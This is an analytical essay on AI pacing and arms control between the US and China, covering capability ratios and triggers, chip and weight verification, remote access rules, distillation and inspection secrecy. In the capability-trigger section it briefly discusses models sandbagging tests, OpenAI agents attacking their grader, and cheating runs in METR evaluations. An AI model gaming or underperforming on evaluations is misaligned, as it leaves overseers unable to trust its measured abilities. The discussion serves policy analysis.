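She is persuasive about pacing, where the only strengths that matter are those that could change during the slowdown, but other strengths may still matter to the wider contest. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of accepting models one to two years behind America's and using them in robots, drones and missile guidance. If China is pursuing that strategy, each country could believe it was winning by its own measure.

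Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, considers the American advantage in computing power, which he puts at about nine to one, more important than a few months' lead in research. The United States could use up some of its research lead and still run far more AI systems than China. He also suggests that it could set the computing power it uses for research at, for example, twice China's, which would be a self-imposed floating ratio.

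Parrack estimates that a company with 3.5 times as much computing power as its rival does research about 1.9 times as fast. Research speed therefore grows roughly with the square root of computing power, so if the United States devoted twice as much computing power to research as China, its research would go about 1.4 times as fast. The United States could keep its lead growing this way while using the rest of its computing power for safety and for running existing models, but it would need to know how much computing power China devotes to research. That is harder to find out than the number of chips China owns.

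He adds that a slower pace may lose less time than it seems to, since accidents also cause delays. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set OpenAI back weeks to months in 2026.

According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei argues in his November essay that the American lead is already big enough for reasonable precautions. A treaty would need a figure, which a government could derive from the purpose of the lead. If safety work on the next generation of models takes six months, and intelligence agencies could misjudge Chinese models by three months, then a nine-month lead is enough for pacing. Any lead beyond that serves some other aim, such as military superiority, and a rival could fairly treat it that way.

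### Why a capability ratio is hard to write

The companies that favour pacing have not agreed on what unit to use. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) lists possible units: a model's capabilities, the allocation of computing power, and the division of resources between running current models and developing new ones. Capability is the closest of these to what people worry about, but also the hardest to express as a ratio.

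A ratio between two measurements makes sense only if zero on the scale means none of the thing measured. Zero tons means no ships, so a fleet of 300,000 tons is three-fifths the size of one of 500,000 in any unit of weight. An index of test scores has no such zero, because its designers choose where the scale begins. Suppose country A's best model scores 160 and country B's scores 150, which puts A about 7 percent ahead. If the designers subtract 140 from every score, the models score 20 and 10, and A's looks twice as capable even though neither model has changed.

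The ten-point difference stays the same when the designers move the scale's starting point, so a treaty could limit the difference, for instance by requiring that A's best model never be more than ten points ahead. The parties would have to agree that ten points represent as much ability at the top of the scale as lower down, and somebody would have to keep the scale consistent while adding harder tests. Companies would also train their models on whatever the index measured.

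Most people in the debate express the lead in months rather than points, but the number of months depends on the method. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* starts from Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, judged by public release. It adds about two months because American companies often delay releasing their best models. It estimates that the lead would be 13 or 14 months if China could not learn from American models. If a rule let the United States slow down by the length of its lead, the choice of method could double the permitted delay.

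Measuring the lead in months is also misleading when the leader slows down. The lead can mean how long ago A reached B's present level, or how long B still needs to reach A's present level. The two measures agree only while both sides advance at the same speed. In the table, A starts seven months ahead and then stops, while B gains one point a month.

| Months after A stops | A's level | B's level | Since A reached B's level | Until B reaches A's level |
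|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 months | 7 months |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 7 months | 4 months |
| 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 months | 1 month |

Analysts who compare release dates use the first definition. In this case they would still find a seven-month lead a month before it disappeared. The second definition gives better warning, but it requires a forecast of B's progress, and inspectors cannot verify a forecast.

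Even a score on one test can depend on how the testers run it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules players must work out, and people can solve all of them. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 62.7 percent using its standard software. On the same day it scored the model at 99.9 percent using software that included OpenAI's own features for managing what information is available to the model during a long task.

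Suppose a Chinese model scored 40 percent. Astra's lead would be 1.6 to 1 with the standard software and 2.5 to 1 with the other software. A treaty that let American models score up to twice as high as Chinese ones would permit Astra on the first result and forbid it on the second. If negotiators compared failure rates instead, the Chinese model's 60 percent would be 1.6 times Astra's 37.3 percent with the standard software and 600 times its 0.1 percent with the other. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison between companies. Negotiators could do the same, but they would be ignoring much of what the model can do in practice.

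Time is a more natural unit. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Zero hours means no ability at such tasks, so it at least makes sense to say that a twenty-hour horizon is twice a ten-hour one. But in June 2026 METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated. METR did not consider the figures robust.

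The estimate is lower if cheating runs count as failures than if they count as successes, and both choices are defensible. A model that breaks the rules to finish a task has not shown the skill the testers wanted to measure, but it has shown an ability that the drafters of a treaty on dangerous AI would want to cover. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 24 is about a year and a half of progress, roughly two and a half times the lead that Epoch AI finds between the two countries.

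### A trigger that is the same for everyone

A law or treaty can avoid comparing rivals by naming a level of ability and stating what happens when a model reaches it. This capability trigger works like an equal ceiling, except that a developer may usually go higher once its safeguards are good enough. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed five principles for American legislation, and the fifth is a capability trigger. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), it would let the authorities stop a model's training or release if the model reached a given level of capability without matching safety and security.

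AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* treats pacing as a question of when developers in a country build AI above a specified level of capability. A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go further and permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The ban would therefore apply regardless of any safeguards.

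With a trigger, the United States could decide how careful to be without knowing how good Chinese models were, and neither country would have to accept a lower limit than the other. But a trigger does not preserve a lead. If the trigger is at 100 points, country A has 95 and country B has 80, A has to stop after five more points while B can add twenty. A government that wants the widest possible lead will therefore favor a trigger only if its own companies can meet the safety requirements first. Sinha expects a system of certificates to freeze the ranking of companies when it starts. That could happen if only the leaders could afford certificates. Otherwise, followers could catch up while the leaders waited for approval.

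The trigger needs a test, and every developer near the limit has a reason to do badly on it. If the limit had been 80 percent on ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI could have kept Astra below it by using the standard software. A developer could also train a model to fail on certain questions. Negotiators could require the best available set-up, much as American export officials rate a chip by its highest theoretical speed. But that speed follows from the chip's design, and nobody can calculate a model's best performance that way, so testers learn only that a model can do at least as well as it did in their test.

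A model might also underperform without being told to. If it can tell that it is being tested and has acquired a goal that a high score would endanger, it could deliberately score lower. The swarm of OpenAI agents that alarmed Amodei tried to break into the program that was grading it. The agents were seeking information or a better result, but a model that can interfere with its grader could in principle lower its score as well as raise it.

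The other difficulty is that nobody can test a model's capability until the model exists, whereas an inspector can work out how much computation a training run will use before it begins. By the time a test shows that a model is over the limit, the company has already done what the rule was supposed to prevent. The 1974 cap on underground nuclear tests had a similar weakness, since nobody could measure an explosion before it happened. Unlike an explosion, though, a model that turns out to be too capable remains afterwards, in a file that its owner can use or copy and a spy can steal.

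Developers can reduce this problem by testing unfinished models at intervals and stopping when the scores get close to the limit. Amodei's plan includes a risk assessment when a company starts training a new leading model and another when it starts using one internally. Such assessments rely on predicting how abilities will develop, and a company that has already paid for most of a training run will tend to predict that the rest is safe.

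Outside evaluators could make cheating harder if they could see how a company trains and tests its models. thezvi praises Anthropic and OpenAI for letting such evaluators in but says the evaluators have not received the full access an employee has, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. A treaty would also require evaluators in Chinese companies, and Beijing would presumably worry at least as much about secrets.

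### A speed limit modelled on SALT

Sinha reports that Amodei's September essay describes four levels of possible cooperation with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One level below the pause is a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, which Amodei modelled on the SALT missile agreements. Sinha objects that satellites could count missile silos, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes. He thinks the plan needs a way to measure how fast AI is improving itself, and that nobody has built one.

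He is right about what can be seen from outside. But the later arms agreements did not depend on satellites alone, and inspectors inside a company could compare successive models and see how much of the research AI was doing. They would still face the problem of which test to use. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days is easier to check because it requires only a date and a record of which models the company used, but somebody still has to decide whether a new model is enough of an improvement for the wait to apply.

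### China, Washington and second place

Simon Goldstein and Salib predict that China will refuse permanent second place, and this applies directly to Amodei's condition. If the United States slows down only as long as it stays ahead, China can never catch up under the arrangement, however well it behaves. Japan rejected a similar position in 1934, even though it was allowed a fleet at a fixed ratio to the American one. China would have no guaranteed ratio, since Amodei wants the gap to be as wide as possible.

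Tolerating a gap while trying to close it is easier than signing an agreement that makes it permanent. Japan's fleet was already smaller than America's before the Washington conference, and the ratio still became a grievance. So even if Chinese leaders can live with being one or two years behind in AI, as Astral Codex Ten's account of their strategy suggests, they might not accept an agreement that left them there.

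Beijing's public response was hostile. Its foreign ministry called the appeals for pacing "fearmongering", according to Leicht and Singer. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accusing the United States of trying to preserve its "monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology". These reactions are understandable, since Amodei combined his appeal with a demand for tighter chip controls. Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, doubts that China will negotiate after Amodei called it a "grave danger", and recommends stressing what both countries stand to lose.

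Singer thinks Beijing's answer reflects its rivalry with the United States and may not last. Chinese companies could change the government's mind if they see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. That would fit the Leuven model, in which the follower's fear matters most, but it would happen only once Chinese models were dangerous enough to frighten the companies that make them.

The Trump administration did not want to slow down either. President Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins" and that the United States had to keep its advantage over China (Kumari 2026, *AI slow down*). According to Sinha, Trump also called the fear of AI a "hoax", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter." If they mean this literally, no lead is large enough to justify slowing down. Companies would find it difficult to slow down together without the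 government's support, since an agreement among competitors to limit their progress could violate antitrust law.

The administration has been more open to other safety measures. In September Trump signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies. Amodei says it recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. When Xi Jinping visited the United States that month, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks on AI, which the Americans call the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese call the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". In Shenzhen in November the two presidents also promised to keep humans involved in military decisions made by AI. Accounts of the two meetings mention no numerical limit on chips, training or model capability, and no agreed ratio between the two countries.

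## How far experience with ships and missiles applies to AI

Nobody has found a good unit for AI capability, so most proposals would instead limit things that inspectors can count. How well that works depends on how closely the parts of an AI system resemble battleships and missile silos, which governments managed to limit. The table compares them on five properties that made the older limits workable. Algorithmic knowledge here means the methods for building and training models.

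| | Battleship | Missile silo | AI chip | Model weights | Algorithmic knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders count it? | Yes, by the dozen | Yes, by the thousand | In principle, by the million | No, anyone may have a copy | No, it has no unit |
| Can they see it? | Yes | Yes, by satellite | Large data centres yes, small groups no | No | No |
| Is it slow to build? | Years | Many months | No, factories make millions a year | Weeks or months to train, minutes to copy | Slow to discover, quick to pass on |
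| Is it in one place with one owner? | One navy | One government, fixed site | One place, but owner and user may be abroad | Many places, many holders | In papers and people's heads |
| Is it gone when scrapped? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if holders delete every copy | No |

Chips are the part of AI most like ships and missiles, because they are physical objects that can be destroyed. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the MIRI treaty proposal, guessed that about three factories make the main component of all AI chips. He also said that one H100 chip draws about as much electricity as an average home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them needs as much as a town. Sites of that size are about as hard to hide as missile silos, but a few dozen chips in an office building are easier to hide.

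The main differences are how many items must be counted and how quickly the balance can change. A small percentage error in a count could miss many thousands of chips, but not a battleship. A country that learned its rival had started building a battleship also had years to respond, whereas chip factories can change the balance within months.

Weights and methods fail nearly every test in the table. That need not ruin a treaty, because older treaties did not restrict knowledge either. Lamberth and Scharre note in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that the agreements of 1868 to 1936 on bullets, gas, aircraft, submarines and warships restricted weapons or their use, never the science behind them. Naval architects needed shipyards to turn their knowledge into warships, and AI developers similarly need chips. But better methods reduce the number of chips needed for a dangerous model,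 whereas even the best naval architect of 1930 needed tens of thousands of tons of steel for a battleship.

### Copying model weights

A country that stole the design of a missile would still have to build the missile, but a copy of an AI model works exactly as well as the original. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up two terabytes. It fits on a portable drive and can be sent over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 27 minutes.

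Deleting a model's weights proves much less than scrapping a warship did. When a navy broke up a battleship, its rivals knew that the fleet had one ship fewer. Inspectors who watch a company delete a file of weights learn nothing about copies elsewhere. A ratio between two countries' stocks of weights would also mean little, since a second copy is useful only to someone with the chips to run it.

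The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which set chip quotas by country, also added an export control on the weights of certain advanced models whose developers keep them private. The US government never enforced this control. Even if enforced, such a rule can only punish a company for sending a file abroad, because nobody can retrieve the file.

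Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights in a data centre with very strong security and monitoring the building closely. The weights would then be in a known place, at least until a copy leaked. After a leak, governments could still limit how many copies anyone runs by limiting chips.

### Renting chips across borders

AI chips, unlike battleships, can be used remotely, so a company in Beijing can train a model on chips in Malaysia. Chris McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations in an interview that, according to the White House, the Chinese company Moonshot had trained its model Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. If so, Thailand's total in a count of chips by location would have included the computing power used to train what is probably China's most capable model.

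American export rules long did not cover remote access to chips. Representative Michael Lawler told Congress that "physical export controls" did not apply to it, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. In early November 2026, Nvidia told data-centre operators that 51 percent of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. This limit is a floating ratio, so an operator with 100,000 chips could rent out 49,000 of them to Chinese companies, and more if its other business grew.

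On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a much tighter rule, a fixed threshold. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives its terms. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give companies with headquarters in China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

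VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the same limit at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, which implies about 36,000 TPP each. The limit applies to one data centre or to several linked ones, so a customer could try renting just under it from each of several unconnected operators. Running at half speed, 758 H100s would take about a month to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where the ban in the MIRI draft begins.

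The rule classifies a chip by the headquarters of whoever uses it. A treaty that set national limits would have to choose between that method and classifying chips by location or ownership. If a company in Singapore owns 100,000 chips in Malaysia and rents them to a Chinese developer, the chips are Malaysian by location, Singaporean by ownership and Chinese by use. Use matters most for security, but it can change every hour, so inspectors would need to meter chip-hours. The naval and missile treaties give little guidance on limiting a flow such as chip-hours, because they limited stocks.

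Enforcement also depends on third countries. The rule requires overseas data centres to identify their users and adds licence requirements for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global News.

### Civilian chips and private owners

The governments at the Washington conference owned the ships they agreed to scrap, whereas private companies own most AI chips and use them mainly for civilian work. Scher lists this difference and the amount of money involved among the weaknesses of his analogy with nuclear arms control. He contrasts the market of about $10 billion for the ozone-destroying chemicals that governments banned in the 1980s with Nvidia's stock-market value of $4 trillion. The two figures measure different things, but the AI industry plainly has far more to lose.

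The closest precedent for AI may be military aircraft between the world wars. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes how the powers discussed limits on air forces but agreed on none. A factory that built airliners could soon build bombers, and American officials ruled out direct limits because nobody could verify where the civilian industry ended. Yet the Allies separated civil from military aviation in Germany after 1919 by sending in supervisors with wide powers, and the British and French governments both thought this worked. The supervisors needed access that no great power would have granted willingly, and Germany had to accept it because it had lost the war.

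AI chips are even harder to classify as civil or military, because a data centre can switch between the two uses without being converted. But private ownership can make inspection easier. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors threaten a state's security less if civilian firms run the sites and a free press already reports on the country. By that reasoning, the United States has less to fear from inspectors than China does, except at data centres that also serve the US armed forces or intelligence agencies.

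### Learning from the leader's models

Chinese AI models improve when American companies release better ones, whereas Japan's fleet did not get stronger when the United States launched a battleship. The improvement comes partly through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes a small model from the Chinese company DeepSeek whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent after training on 800,000 examples from a stronger model. The stronger model was also DeepSeek's, so the experiment shows how well distillation works, but not how much China has gained from American models. Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

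ChinaTalk puts China about 6 to 7 months behind, in line with the average measured by Epoch AI, which conceals gaps of between four and 14 months. ChinaTalk's figure of 13 to 14 months for a China that could not follow the United States comes largely from the Institute for Progress, which started from computing power. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad. Judging by how capability has grown with computing power in the past, that should give a lead of about 13 months. The institute then estimated that distillation wins back half:

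13 − 6.5 = 6.5 months

A sixteenfold advantage in computing power is four doublings, so if each doubling adds the same amount of time to the American lead, each adds about 3.25 months. American developers could give up half their computing power and lose only 3.25 months of their 13-month lead. This is one reason ChinaTalk argues that a slowdown would hurt the United States less than many people expect. Another is that if American companies held back new models for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have about six months' less progress to learn from.

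ChinaTalk cautions that the evidence behind the 6.5 months is scarce and that other estimates vary a good deal. It adds that distillation is only one way of following. Chinese developers can also buy training data more cheaply a few months after the Americans, read about methods that work, or steal secrets, so the true benefit of following may be larger. Adding ChinaTalk's two months for models that American companies have not yet released gives a gap of nine months today and more than 15 without any following, so its reasoning also supports a range other than the one it published.

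Other evidence also supports this but doesn't establish how large the effect is. Saif Khan, a researcher in Washington, estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation. Anthropic says China is close because of distillation and gaps in export controls, but it has a commercial interest in stopping both. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has different interests, and he banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he thought copying could keep closing the gap but would make it difficult to overtake the leader. China also has many strong researchers and has led in methods that make models cheaper to run, so cutting it off might push it to invent more.

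Anthropic says its newest safeguards have reduced the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. Developers who pay to use Claude for programming still see every file it edits and every test it runs, and a rival can train on those actions even when the model's reasoning is hidden.

This means that a treaty ratio based on chips understates the follower's position, and that limiting only the leader also slows the follower somewhat, which was never true of battleships.

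### Inspection against secrecy

Coe and Vaynman ask why states so often arm when an agreement would leave both sides better off. They argue that fear of cheating doesn't fully explain this, because a state can prove its good faith by letting inspectors in. But inspectors may also learn how to attack the base they visit, or how weak the host's other forces are. An agreement is possible only if inspection can expose cheating without revealing enough to endanger the host.

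Their model shows when states can do without inspectors. Leaving out the discount for later payoffs, a state will keep to such an agreement if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the agreement saves by avoiding conflict, which the other side can offer as a reward for compliance. G is how much better off the cheater is if it succeeds than if it is punished, and k is the cost of trying. The left-hand side is the reward a cheater can expect to lose, and the right-hand side is what it can expect to gain.

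Suppose S is 10, G is 30 and k is 1. If an attempt to cheat has a 10 percent chance of success in each period, spies need to detect only 11 percent of unfinished attempts to make cheating unattractive. At 20 percent, they need to detect 38 percent. Weapons that a state can build quickly therefore need much better monitoring, and producing AI chips and completing training runs take less time than building battleships.

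Coe and Vaynman use this to explain why the interwar powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. In 1921 a British assessment held that the Admiralty would soon hear of any new battleship "from one source or another", so the treaties needed no inspectors. Spies were good at counting finished ships, but they could be late in finding new ones and poor at estimating their weight. By Churchill's account, the Admiralty missed the start of construction on two German battleships in 1934, and Germany lied about the Bismarck's weight.

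When spying cannot settle whether a country is complying, outsiders may misread its refusal to admit inspectors, as happened with Iraq in the 1990s. Saddam Hussein had suspended his programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still kept inspectors away from his palaces and security service. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. American officials took his obstruction as proof that he was hiding weapons. Similarly, if China closed a data centre to inspectors to protect military work that the treaty allowed, outsiders could wrongly conclude that it was cheating.

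An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, argues that the problem is worse for AI because each improvement in monitoring also reveals more. It considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size. To check that a run stayed below the limit, a monitor might ask how many chips were used, how they were connected, how heavily they were used and what data passed between them. The answers would also show how fast the country could mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are. Even a series of reports that only confirmed compliance could reveal the timing of a company's experiments if an analyst combined them with data on power use and hiring and with satellite images. AI makes such analysis easier, and a rival can store the data until it has better systems to analyse it.

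The article's historical example is the nuclear test ban talks of 1963. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Each government based its number on how much uncertainty it would tolerate, not on seismology, and in the end they banned only the tests they could detect without inspectors. Negotiators on AI could likewise leave out what they cannot check safely, but that might mean leaving out secret training, the activity they most want to stop.

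The argument is persuasive for detailed records but weaker for very coarse ones, since a yes-or-no answer every three months reveals far less than an hourly log. The War on the Rocks article proposes a remedy called "filterability", a design that lets the inspected country verify exactly what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. It concedes that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined state.

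### Proofs of chip use that disclose little

Engineers are looking for ways to verify one fact about a computation without revealing anything else. The purest form is a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical proof that a computer carried out a stated computation, which does not expose the data. An operator could use one to show that a job ran an approved model while keeping the weights secret. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that such proofs take little computation to check but a lot to produce, because the prover has to recompute every intermediate step of the network in a special kind of arithmetic. The proofs do not require anyone to trust the chip's manufacturer, but each covers only a computation that the operator chose to declare, so they cannot rule out undeclared jobs.

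Trusted execution environments are cheaper to run. These are sealed areas of a processor that even the machine's owner should not be able to read, and Nvidia's H100 has one. In principle, the chip could report what kind of job it ran without revealing the details. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still says this needs research and development before regulators could rely on it. The main difficulty, according to Scher, is that the state being inspected has the chips and can spend heavily on breaking into them.

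*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring a cluster's cables instead of its chips, by taking digital fingerprints of all data that enters or leaves the cluster. This avoids the need for a processor that both countries trust, but the fingerprints are only raw evidence, and inspectors would need further methods to decide whether the work was legal.

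A simpler method is to limit the speed of the connection between a group of chips and the outside. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to the outside. Suppose the outside link carries 100 megabits a second. A thousand simultaneous text answers need only about three megabits a second. But if the chips were helping to train a model with 100 billion weights, each full exchange of updates would be about 200 gigabytes and take more than four hours. Large-scale training across many such groups would be impractically slow unless developers found ways to train with much less communication, which they are trying to do. The method needs only minor changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code.

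Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of development, but they thought engineers could design and test one kind of secure processor in under two years and attach it to existing chips. Where technology is missing, they would rely on more physical access, which brings back the problem of secrecy.

None of these methods covers chips that a country has not declared. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that researchers could develop better algorithms in a small secret data centre and use them there, whatever the monitors saw elsewhere. At declared sites, inspectors could check training data for signs of banned methods, such as text written by an AI, but a developer might still disguise a forbidden job as a permitted one.

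### How the two camps use the precedents

Opponents of an AI treaty often cite the Washington Naval Treaty first. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market research group in Washington, advises the United States to talk to China but not to sign an agreement. It argues that Japan left the naval system in 1934 and built freely, while its former partners were stuck with fleets designed around the treaty.

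The dates do not support this well. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, but the limits bound it until the end of 1936, and Congress had done more than the treaty to keep the American fleet small. R Street's argument fits the 1936 treaty better. It limited new British, American and French battleships to 35,000 tons, while Japan, which was outside the treaty, was free to start the Yamato, which weighed more than 60,000. But the treaty let its members respond to what outsiders built, and in 1938 they raised the limit to 45,000 tons.

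R Street's second example is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union secretly violated on a huge scale. The example is accurate and is a strong warning against an AI agreement that rests on promises. It is less relevant to an agreement with inspectors, because the convention has no standing system of international verification. R Street adds that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage. That is true of a model's capability, but TPP is a roughly equivalent measure for chips. The negotiators at Washington had to define tonnage, too.

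Dodge and Hochberg (2026) go further in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy. They argue that China would cheat, as Germany did under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union did in the Cold War, while American courts made American companies comply. They also argue that computing power, weights, talent and electricity can't be inspected. According to their footnote, the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing that passage.

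The other powers knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did little. Coe and Vaynman's evidence that Allied supervision worked while it lasted means that the failure was one of enforcement. In 1935 Britain even agreed to a German fleet larger than the treaty allowed. Better inspection of AI chips would not help if governments were unwilling to act on the findings, and they would have much less time to decide than governments had with battleships.

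The Soviet and Russian record is more mixed than Dodge and Hochberg suggest. Moscow cheated on biological weapons and exploited loose wording about missiles and tanks. But it also destroyed thousands of weapons under the European treaty, and Washington never accused Russia of exceeding the numerical limits of New START. Dodge and Hochberg's claim that China strongly wants AI arms control is hard to reconcile with Beijing's hostile response to American calls for a slowdown. They also want strict export controls on chips, which customs officers could enforce only if they could find and trace the chips.

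Scher uses the same history to show that limits are possible. He cites the American-Soviet nuclear agreements, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the bans on chemical and biological weapons, and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. He claims only that states have done similar things before, and the START and European treaties support this for counting and inspecting hardware. They offer no precedent for his proposed ban on AI research, and Scher calls verifying that ban one of the plan's weak points.

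Lamberth and Scharre find that arms control most often succeeds with weapons that are not especially valuable, which would make AI harder to limit. Yet states did limit battleships and long-range missiles, the most prized weapons of their time. It helped that few countries had them. Lamberth and Scharre observe that the American-Soviet treaties could have very complicated rules because only two governments had to agree on them.

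The leading country's expected gain from winning may matter more than any of these parallels. War on the Rocks notes that some nuclear agreements rested on each side accepting that the other could destroy it. A country that expected a lead in AI to bring lasting dominance would not have that reason for restraint, and would have almost no other. Scher believes that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, including its makers, so nobody could win the race. A government that agreed with him would have a stronger motive for restraint than any naval power had in 1922.
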